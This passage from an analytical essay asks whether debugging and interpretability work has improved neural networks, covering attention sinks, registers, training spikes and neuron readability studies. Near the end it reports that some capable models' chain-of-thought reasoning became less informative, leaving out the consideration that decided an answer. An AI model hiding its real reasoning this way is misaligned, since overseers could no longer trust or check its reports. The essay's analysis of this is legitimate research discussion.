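Several of the best-documented faults involve attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. In an image model, it is a small square of the picture. An attention head computes three vectors, or lists of numbers, for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of each token j and gets a score:

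z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a query. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

a_ij = e^(z_ij) / Σ_m e^(z_im)

The head's output for token i is the average of all the values, weighted by a_ij. The weights are positive and add up to 1. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

If the scores are ten times as large, the first token gets 99.995% of the weight, and a small change in its score barely changes that weight. The slope of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a). This is about 0.22 for the original scores and 0.00005 for the larger ones, so training with the larger scores can hardly correct which tokens the head attends to.

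*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes a training failure at Google. At the time, the largest image transformer that used all its weights on every image had 4 billion parameters. When the researchers trained one with about 8 billion, the loss fell normally at first but was climbing steadily within 2,000 steps. They recorded the attention scores, which had quickly passed 50,000, and found that the heads were putting nearly all their weight on single tokens. Builders had previously kept larger image transformers stable by lowering the learning rate.

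The team fixed the fault by normalizing the queries and keys. Layer normalization rescales a vector so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes its length √d. The dot product of two such vectors is at most d, and attention divides it by √d, so no score can exceed √d. In the team's largest model d was 128, which gives a limit of about 11.3, unless the network learns to scale the vectors up again.

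With this change, the 8-billion-parameter model trained normally, and the team then built one with 22 billion. A simple classifier using the new model's features was right on 89.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 89.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model. On a harder set of photographs, it was right on 74.3%, compared with 71.5%. These differences understate the benefit of the change, since the old recipe had stopped working well short of 22 billion parameters.

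The diagnosis came before the performance it made possible, as the debugging view predicts. But the fix, query and key normalization, existed before the fault did. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) credits it to a paper from 2020. The diagnosis mattered because it showed the builders which of many known tricks to use.

Wortsman and colleagues, also at Google, then reproduced the fault in small models by raising the learning rate, which made it possible to study with much less compute. They found that the same normalization fixed it there. The attention scores grew because the queries and keys both got longer. Doubling both lengths quadruples the score, and the researchers suspected that this quadratic growth caused the instability.

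The researchers could also predict the failure. Every model whose largest score passed 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the largest scores in models of increasing size, and it implied that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, its scores were close to the forecast and it diverged. In a separate test, they set the scores to various sizes in a network with only 10 million parameters. Its loss got worse at scores of about 1,000, and by 10,000 it predicted text less well than a version with no attention or other hidden layers. This is good evidence that large scores cause the damage, because the researchers set the scores themselves.

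Researchers also looked for faults that nobody had reported yet. As models grew, their gradients were shrinking towards 10^−8, a constant that the usual optimizer adds to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. At that size, the constant dominates the denominator and the weights barely change. Reducing it to 10^−15 improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate. The original question came from scaling up models, but researchers got this far only once they could experiment on models inexpensive enough to ruin.

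The fault has since returned in new forms. Many teams now use Muon, an optimizer that updates each matrix of weights as a whole. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes scores that kept growing under Muon even though the team had normalized the queries and keys. The team had normalized all the heads in a layer together, so a few heads could become very large while the total stayed constant. When the team compared optimizers and types of normalization with everything else unchanged, normalizing each head separately fixed the problem. Wortsman and colleagues had reported three years earlier that this worked better.

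Other teams limit the scores more directly. According to *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025), the developers of the language model Kimi K2 traced loss spikes to certain heads and introduced QK-Clip, a rule that scales down the weights behind excessive scores. In early experiments for *Motif 3* (2026), this rule shrank a shared set of key weights almost to zero, faster than training could restore them. NVIDIA's engineers met the exception to the √d limit while building a model for tables of data. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that normalization kept the loss nearly flat while the learned multipliers on the queries and keys kept growing. Builders now know where to look, but they have to diagnose the fault again when a new optimizer or layout brings it back.

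### Attention sinks

Another problem is that a head's weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) discovered how models deal with this while trying to save memory, in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. A chatbot stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the conversation. Keeping only the most recent ones would limit that growth, but the models' performance collapsed as soon as the very first tokens were dropped.

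The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. On a book of 65,000 tokens, the language model Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised the perplexity only to 5.60, so their meaning mattered little.

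In a smaller version of the model, the researchers saw that heads in all but the first two layers put much of their weight on the first token, whatever that token was. They called such a token an attention sink. Suppose a head can attend to five tokens and none of them is relevant. If all five scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 0.2, and the head passes on an average of five irrelevant values. The model can avoid this by learning to give the first token a score of 5. That token's weight is then e^5/(e^5 + 4), or about 0.974, and each of the others gets less than 0.007. If the first token's value is close to zero, the head contributes almost nothing. But if a program deletes that token to save memory, the weight of each remaining token rises to 0.25, about 38 times what it was.

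The first token is a convenient attention sink because every later token can attend to it. Keeping the first four tokens let existing models process up to 4 million tokens without retraining. This was up to 22 times as fast as the only workable alternative, which recomputed the whole window for every new token. The models still couldn't use any of the text they had dropped.

Xiao and colleagues tested their explanation by training small models. One was trained with an extra token at the start of every example to serve as a sink, and afterwards it needed to keep only that initial token. Another used a version of softmax whose weights can add up to less than 1. If sinks formed only because softmax weights must add up to 1, this model shouldn't have needed to keep any initial tokens. But its perplexity fell from 19.90 with one initial token to 18.01 with four, so the explanation was probably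 incomplete.

Other researchers had already reached a similar idea from a different fault. Extreme activations make it hard to store a model's numbers in fewer bits. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) proposed a softmax that can give a token a weight of exactly zero, which reduces the need for such activations. Later, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reported that in Llama-2-7B the first token's vector suddenly becomes very long around the second layer, just as the sink appears. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that these "massive activations" emerge within one layer.

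Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, showed that massive activations and sinks occur together largely because of where modern transformers apply normalization. When they changed the placement, models could have one without the other. LeCun co-wrote the paper, and the case partly fits his view that explanations follow inventions. A rough explanation was enough to solve the memory problem in 2023, and researchers were still working out the details more than two years later.

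### Spare tokens for image models

Image transformers behaved similarly. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) began with a disappointing result. The image model DINO had worked very well with a program that uses a model's internal features to find objects in photographs. Its successor, DINOv2, did well on other tasks but badly with this program.

DINOv2 divides a photograph into small patches and treats each patch as a token. Researchers found that about 2% of the token vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers lay mostly in uniform areas of background. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after about a third of training.

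The researchers trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what the outliers contained. The classifiers predicted a patch's position in the photograph correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from an outlier. But when classifiers were trained to identify the type of aircraft in the photograph, they were right 17.1% of the time with an ordinary token and 79.1% with an outlier. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to recognize patches with little useful content and to reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

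They therefore gave the network a few extra tokens, called registers, which correspond to no image patch and are discarded at the end. The outliers disappeared. On one standard set of photographs, DINOv2's score for finding objects rose from 35.3 to 55.4. A model trained on labeled photographs improved from 11.7 to 27.1, but one trained on captions fell from 38.8 to 37.1. Registers made little difference to ordinary image classification.

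This is strong evidence for the debugging view. A fault prompted researchers to examine what a trained network was storing, and they used what they found to improve new models, including one unrelated to the original complaint. They couldn't fully determine why some training methods produce outliers and others don't, and an earlier paper on translation had already proposed spare tokens. The case is weaker evidence for the claim about scale. The fault appeared only in large models, but no training run had failed, and somebody noticed the problem in DINOv2 only by using it for something else.

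### Gated attention

Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities arrived at another remedy in the opposite order. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention and then investigated why the best one worked. Their gates work like those in an LSTM:

Y′ = Y · σ(XW)

Here Y is a head's output, X is the current token's vector, W is a set of learned weights and σ is the logistic sigmoid. When the gate is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, so it no longer needs a sink.

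| Model with 15 billion parameters | Perplexity | Score on a general knowledge test (MMLU) | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% |
| Gate on each head's output | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% |
| The same gate, unable to go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1% |
| Gate on the values instead | 5.820 | 59.17 | 29.7% |

The gate on each head's output nearly eliminated the sink and gave the best results. The restricted gate left the sink almost intact but still achieved nearly half of the improvement in perplexity, so removing the sink can't be the only benefit. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate making each head's calculation less linear, which lets the head represent more.

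Gating also nearly eliminated loss spikes in a smaller model. In one experiment, the ordinary model diverged at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated one did slightly better than it had at a lower rate. The largest gain came on a test of long texts. After the researchers adapted two models to read 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 and the ordinary one scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge they have no rigorous explanation for this.

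Performance came first here, but only slightly, since the same paper contains both the search and the analysis. Other builders soon used the result. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compared gates with dedicated sink tokens in a 100-billion-parameter model. The gated version averaged 64.4 on six tests and the sink-token version 62.5, so the developers adopted gates.

### From induction heads to rival architectures

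The best-known example of interpretability leading to new architectures began with a success. In 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Nobody had designed the model to have this ability, called in-context learning.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic explained part of in-context learning in 2022. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later contains "Marie". An attention head in an early layer has copied information about each token into the next one, so the model's representation of "Curie" includes the fact that it follows "Marie". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Marie" uses that information to locate "Curie" and makes the model more likely to predict it. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, just when models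 get much better at using earlier text. In small models, switching the heads off made in-context learning worse. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the improvement appeared together.

Other researchers were looking for an alternative to attention that needed less computation. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. State-space models avoid this by carrying forward a summary of fixed size, but they were worse at language. In late 2022, one group used two artificial tasks to find out why. One required the model to do what an induction head does. The other tested associative recall; for example, after reading "a 4, b 7, c 2, b", the model should answer 7. Existing state-space models did poorly, so the group designed an architecture called H3, with a layer that could remember recent tokens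 and compare them with later ones.

Similar tests guided the design of Hyena (2023), an architecture based on very long filters. Simran Arora and colleagues then found that most of the remaining gap between such models and transformers came from the models' weaker recall of things mentioned earlier in the text. Their architecture, BASED (2024), combines an approximation of attention that takes less compute with exact attention over a short stretch of text.

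The designers mainly took a test from the interpretability work, and none of them copied a circuit from a trained transformer. The test, associative recall, wasn't new. Researchers had already used it in 2014 to evaluate networks with external memory. Olsson and colleagues gave a reason to believe that this small puzzle mattered for language. Potts counts H3 and BASED among the clear cases in which interpretability improved models. That seems fair, but they are only a partly convincing answer to Dan H's demand for one decisive example, because the designers might have chosen the same test without the interpretability work.

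None of these architectures has replaced the transformer. Descendants of Hyena are used to model DNA, where sequences are extremely long. H3 had the most influential successor, Mamba, whose basic block builds on H3's. The language model *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is a hybrid of Mamba and a transformer. Such hybrids keep some attention layers partly because a fixed-size summary can't hold everything the model may later need to recall, the weakness the tests had exposed.

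### What training reports from 2026 say about failed runs

Recent training reports are a more direct test of whether expensive failures force teams to understand them. NVIDIA's training run for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a model with 550 billion parameters, failed twice. After about 8 trillion tokens, the loss began to climb. The engineers traced this to their decision to save time by adding up the output layer's gradients at lower precision. Two auxiliary parts of the model, which predict tokens further ahead, shared that layer, and their contributions to the gradients were so small that rounding erased them. Training recovered after the engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model and restored the precision.

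At about 16 trillion tokens, the loss climbed again. This time the engineers compared activations and other measurements across the whole run, and with those of a smaller model, but "could not find a smoking gun". The model was a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to only a few. One expert had been receiving up to 12 times its fair share of tokens, and activations in the early layers had been growing abnormally since about 7.5 trillion tokens. Either could have been a symptom rather than the cause. The engineers could keep the loss under control by going back and reducing the learning rate earlier than planned, so they did that and cut training to 20 trillion tokens. The run was expensive enough to give them a reason to investigate the fault, but also a reason to stop investigating once they had a way to finish.

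DeepSeek's engineers similarly found two measures that worked against spikes in a model of 1.6 trillion parameters, but left open why they work. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), going back to a saved copy didn't keep the spikes from recurring. The engineers noticed that spikes always came with extreme activations in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make these worse. They capped the activations and, for a while after each spike, used a slightly older copy of the weights to choose experts.

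*Step 3.5 Flash* got further, partly because its developers had invested in measurement. The 4,096 processors produced nearly 6 million messages at each training step, and the developers built a separate system to collect them without slowing the run. It revealed that the activations of one or two experts in the deepest layers were exploding while the training loss looked normal. Limiting those experts' weights only delayed the explosion, but capping their activations prevented it. The developers traced the problem partly to pairs of tokens that very often occur together, because an expert could specialize in such a pair and then dominate the model's output. They also used simulations to trace some unrecoverable spikes to rounding errors in Muon, and changed the number format for that one calculation. Those spikes did not return, and the full run had only one spike.

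Sometimes the cause is simpler. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to training sequences with very little variety, such as one token repeated from beginning to end. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how engineers suspected that long documents were making their batches uneven. They mixed documents more thoroughly for the last phase of training, and the step-to-step variation in loss fell by a factor of 2.4, although the data also changed at that point.

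Bad data can't explain every spike. As Chen and colleagues point out, PaLM's developers fed the same data to different saved copies of the model and the spikes didn't recur, so the state of the model must matter as well. Many teams still have no general explanation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, reports that the size of the gradient gave little warning of spikes and that the developers handled them with restarts and rollbacks. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) demonstrates a spike in a model with two parameters, where steps that are too large for a steep part of the loss make the weights jump to a flatter part. It is an open question whether spikes in large runs work the same way.

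These reports also describe models that the teams managed to finish and release, so successful diagnoses are probably overrepresented here too.

### Whether this counts as interpretability

Potts's wide definition of interpretability covers studies of extreme activations and attention sinks. Some may object that the builders were only troubleshooting, but Potts is right that informality shouldn't disqualify this work. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks is a simple experiment, but it provides evidence about how a trained model uses those tokens.

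Djolonga and colleagues understood exactly why their image model had been diverging. Yet in their published description of the finished model, they warn that "it is difficult to understand how the model arrived at a specific decision". Their diagnosis concerned the size of the attention scores and would have been the same whatever the model had learned to recognize. NVIDIA's rounding error was also unrelated to what the model had learned. Both discoveries are about training, so they support the debugging view only if interpretability includes training dynamics.

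The work on attention sinks and register tokens is harder to dismiss, because it is interpretability even in a fairly strict sense. Researchers found out what particular tokens were doing inside trained networks and used this to predict what would happen if they removed those tokens or supplied substitutes. The work on experts that specialized in common pairs of tokens is similar.

This understanding is still local, however. Darcet and colleagues learned where DINOv2 stores information about a whole photograph, but not how it recognizes an aircraft. They could remove the outliers without knowing that, or which neurons produced them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later identified those neurons and edited their activations to get the effect of registers in models that had already finished training. By then, anyone who could afford to train a new model had been able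 to fix the problem for almost two years.

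## Whether networks that perform better are easier to interpret

Darcet and colleagues learned what outlier tokens were for by investigating them. On the legibility view, which Shah defended in 2019, stronger networks should be easier to interpret even if nobody has looked inside them yet. Researchers who measured interpretability in different ways have reached nearly opposite answers about whether this is true.

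### Asking people to predict a unit's response

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, had two reasons to think scale might make networks easier to interpret. Networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on more human-like features. Larger networks have more units, so there is less need for one unit to respond to several different things.

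They tested this on more than 1,900 people recruited online. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. Some participants got real photographs as examples, while others got synthetic images made with the visualization technique that Olah used.

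The nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their ImageNet accuracy was between about 60% and 85%. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network, showed each unit to 30 people and kept about 76,000 answers after removing careless participants.

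With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognize the pattern, they recognized it in about 60% of trials, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest. With synthetic images, scores were lower for every network and tended to fall as the networks' accuracy rose. That decline may partly reflect the tool that generated the images, which researchers had developed mainly on GoogLeNet, although Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its most important settings for each network.

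They then made the task harder for two of the networks. The first test had used the photographs in ImageNet that activated each unit most and least. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs, around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, participants did far worse. With synthetic examples, they did little better than guessing. The participants had learned what activates a unit most or least, but not much about how it normally behaves.

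This is good evidence that size and accuracy don't make individual units more readable, at least with those tools. But the largest network had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and all nine are tiny compared with current language models. The test also can't establish that a unit has a single meaning. If a unit responded to both cats and cars, the examples would include both, and a participant could still pick out a new photograph of a cat. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that the networks might already be interpretable with a method nobody had found yet. Three years later, a researcher who had helped establish the opposite belief argued that this was the case.

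### The neuron for cats and cars

Researchers believed that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they seem to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition. A network with fewer neurons than concepts to represent can use one neuron for two concepts, with little confusion as long as they rarely occur together. If the pairings are arbitrary, there is no point in asking what a neuron means.

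Anthropic (2023) said that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and its researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, which people then try to name. Researchers who use one are studying an approximation of the model instead of the model itself.

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, worked with Olah on the early evidence for superposition. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread it. According to *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay by 雷峰网 (Leiphone), the old visualization program tended to add whiskers and fur to its images because ImageNet contains so many animals. Cammarata's team made the program follow how real images activate a neuron, and also looked at what lowers the activation. They concluded that the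 neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces and jets of flame raise its activation, and balls and wheels lower it.

InceptionV1's last layer was the hardest to interpret, and researchers could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with changes that other engineers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the amount of data and the size of the network the same. He judged 99–100% of the neurons in the new last layer to be easily interpretable.

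If this holds up, it is the best case so far for a version of the legibility view. Engineers trying to get deep layers to train properly unintentionally made those layers more readable. Leiphone also reports that Cammarata said better-performing models are easier to interpret. But it reports that even the original InceptionV1 looked much more readable with the new tools, so the architectural changes can't account for the whole rise from almost none to nearly all.

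Cammarata agrees with Zimmermann and colleagues that size doesn't determine how interpretable a network is. He trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In a small one, a single neuron might cover every kind of car, whereas a large one has separate neurons for many kinds. He also tried to force superposition by shrinking one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. According to Leiphone, the ten neurons were still readable but each responded to a wider range of features. One detected the curves and rings that ten curve detectors had split by angle.

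The two studies conflict over ConvNeXt. Zimmermann and colleagues found its units slightly harder to predict than InceptionV1's, while Cammarata's team found more than 99% of the neurons in its last layer readable. The studies sampled different layers and used different pictures. Cammarata's team also judged for themselves whether a neuron made sense, while Zimmermann and colleagues asked strangers to predict its behavior and counted their mistakes. Showing strangers the Cammarata team's pictures for both networks would be a fairly cheap way to find out which of these differences matters.

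The history of InceptionV1 also shows that a network can be readable without being understood. Google's engineers built it in 2014, and Cammarata thinks researchers misunderstood its most famous neuron for years. If he is right, people spent much of that time using more readable designs without knowing they were more readable. Better training may have made interpretation easier, but people still had to do the interpreting, and they did it long after the network performed well.

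### How many neurons have one job

Language models also have neurons, in the layers between their attention layers. In many current models, a neuron computes its activation a from the current token's vector x and then adds a multiple of a fixed vector w to it:

a = SiLU(g · x) · (u · x)

x ← x + a · w

Here g, u and w are learned, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and close to 0 when z is very negative. SiLU(g · x) works as a gate, and u · x largely determines the sign of the activation. If g · x is 4 and u · x is −2, the activation is about −7.9, so the neuron subtracts about 7.9 times w. If g · x is −6 and u · x is still −2, the activation is about 0.03, so the neuron adds almost nothing.

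A neuron can therefore do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Cammarata calls the two sides poles and counts them separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%.

The essay cites two earlier figures for language models, both from 2023 and both far lower. OpenAI researchers, including Cammarata, used one language model to explain the neurons of another and considered about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. In a small model at Anthropic, a rater scored neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got a 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. But an even earlier Anthropic project had found that a person could quickly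 form a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in an ordinary language model, according to *LessWrong*'s summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*.

| Model | Test of readability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model in Anthropic's SoLU project | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% of neurons |
| Model in OpenAI's 2023 project | Automated explanation, most generous measure | About 1.7% of neurons |
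| Anthropic's one-layer model, 2023 | A rater's score from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | The pole has one main job | About 90% of poles |

The first three results come from roughly the same period but differ widely, so the rise to 90% can't measure how much more readable models have become. The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed together. Counting poles separately also raises the percentage, since a neuron with two unrelated functions counts as readable if each pole has one of them.

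Cammarata acknowledges how much the figure depends on whether weaker activations are counted. One neuron responds most strongly to text about the Titanic, and more weakly to text about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Including the weaker activations makes it appear to have several related functions instead of one. In small samples where he considered only strong activations, he estimated that closer to 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too much on any single score.

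He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron builds on what it already detects to detect related things as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". A reader who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

The danger is that a clever person can connect almost any two things by a chain of this kind. Leiphone describes a hypothetical neuron that starts out responding to yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli, by way of yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields. Cammarata's best reply is that he watched neurons develop during training, so he didn't have to invent the steps afterwards. It would still help to know how often observers would find equally convincing chains where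 none existed.

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict social emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper describes similar false positives in interpretability, where several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Any claim that networks that perform better are easier to interpret therefore needs a comparison with networks that have learned nothing.

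### Testing descriptions of neurons

Cammarata's colleagues also tested whether a description of a neuron could predict its behavior. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents study neurons in a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and write a short description of each. Using the description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

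Random text is an easy comparison, like the extreme photographs in Zimmermann and colleagues' first test. The researchers also set harder tasks. They switched a neuron off, replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Where the neuron was strongly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are much better evidence than a researcher's opinion that a neuron looks easy to interpret, because a vague or mistaken description would usually fail such tests.

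Tigges and colleagues also responded to the complaint that people understand only extreme activations. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations hardly affect the output, there is less need to explain them. But the range they consider important starts at about the 97th percentile, and Zimmermann and colleagues' participants struggled even at the 99th. The two studies' networks are too different to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that better descriptions explain much of the difference between their results. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

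Researchers outside Goodfire had also reached part of this conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description of a model using its neurons could be as sparse as one using autoencoder features. Autoencoders had been used partly because they were supposed to give a simpler description.

The theoretical case came from Anthropic in November 2026. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that researchers had concentrated on what activates a neuron and neglected what it adds to the model's calculation. For example, one neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic because these inputs are unrelated, but in both cases it makes the model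 more likely to output the word "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the evangelist.

This follows from the formula above. A neuron can respond to many inputs, but it can only add a multiple of w. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. That answers a second objection, that researchers would have to learn a new code for every layer.

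A third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but they found that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. In a companion article, they report that neurons can help an auditor find behaviors hidden in a model.

The 1% figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, because a neuron could have five unrelated functions on five different occasions and never contribute two concepts at once. Anthropic's result makes neurons a more sensible place to look, but it doesn't show that each one has a single function. None of this work compares weak language models with strong ones, a comparison needed to support the legibility view.

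### More neurons to read

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used Goodfire's sparsity test to compare 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, it measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of ordinary models tested, growing sixfold in Qwen3 but only 1.4-fold in Granite.

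The two results apply to different tasks. Finding out what one neuron does may be no harder in a larger model. But a complete explanation of why the largest Gemma model chose a particular word has to cover about 20 times as many active neurons as it would for the smallest, as well as how they interact. Even if each neuron is readable, the whole model may not be, just as Lipton doubted that anyone could follow thousands of readable decision trees.

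inneratom-ai also disputed Goodfire's own number. Tigges and colleagues left one part of their model untouched, an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert's neurons too, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. By ranking all the neurons together, the group got this down to 12%. These are still small shares, so the correction doesn't undermine the claim that the model is sparse. It does show that a headline number can more than double when somebody changes what counts.

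Another critique, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), asked which texts Goodfire had used and requested tests on gibberish, system prompts, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. The request is fair, because people want to understand a model partly to predict what it will do in untested situations. A description based on ordinary text may be accurate for such text but fail on the input that causes a fault. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network similarly looked reliable until they tested it on X-rays from a third hospital system.

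Researchers were divided over Cammarata's essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

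Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90% are less contradictory than they look, because one can know the main function of most neurons and still understand very little of what a model does with them. Cammarata said it was an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and benefits if people think models are readable, which is another reason to wait for others to repeat its measurements. inneratom-ai has said it will test the 90% figure next.

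### Written reasoning that tells readers less

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read this chain of thought without special tools. If better models were generally easier to interpret, one might expect this text to become clearer as models improve.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is an early example of a network that performed better but was harder to interpret. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported training it with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format, without examples of reasoning written for people to read. Its accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly reduced performance.

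That is a small but unusually direct measurement of a conflict between performance and readability. This kind of training reinforces whatever text leads to the right answer, so the text stays readable to people only as long as readable text works at least as well as the alternatives, or someone gives up some performance to keep it readable.

In 2026, written reasoning became less informative in some of the most capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A chain of thought can stay readable and still become less informative, because a model that can do more of its reasoning in its activations may write less of it down and may omit the consideration that decided the answer.

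Proponents of the legibility view therefore need to specify what becomes more legible. Neurons could be getting easier to describe while written reasoning gets less useful, because different pressures shape them. A reader can also check a page of reasoning in minutes, whereas Goodfire needed teams of AI agents to describe neurons. Even good descriptions of every neuron wouldn't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

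### The price of a readable model

If readability doesn't reliably come with performance, builders can aim for it directly. How much performance they give up by doing so depends on whether accurate methods tend to be opaque, as the "common view" in MIRI's essay holds.

In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI program had included a chart showing accuracy falling as explainability rose. Rudin pointed out that the chart wasn't based on actual data.

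Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A computer search for simple rules found a model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predicts no arrest. On data from one Florida county, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS.

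More generally, many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and if that set of models is large, it probably contains one that people can follow. Rudin also argued that interpretable models can end up more accurate, because people who can see what a model relies on will notice errors in the data and correct them before the next version. This applies the debugging view to simple models, and Lipton's example of asthma patients shows how it could work.

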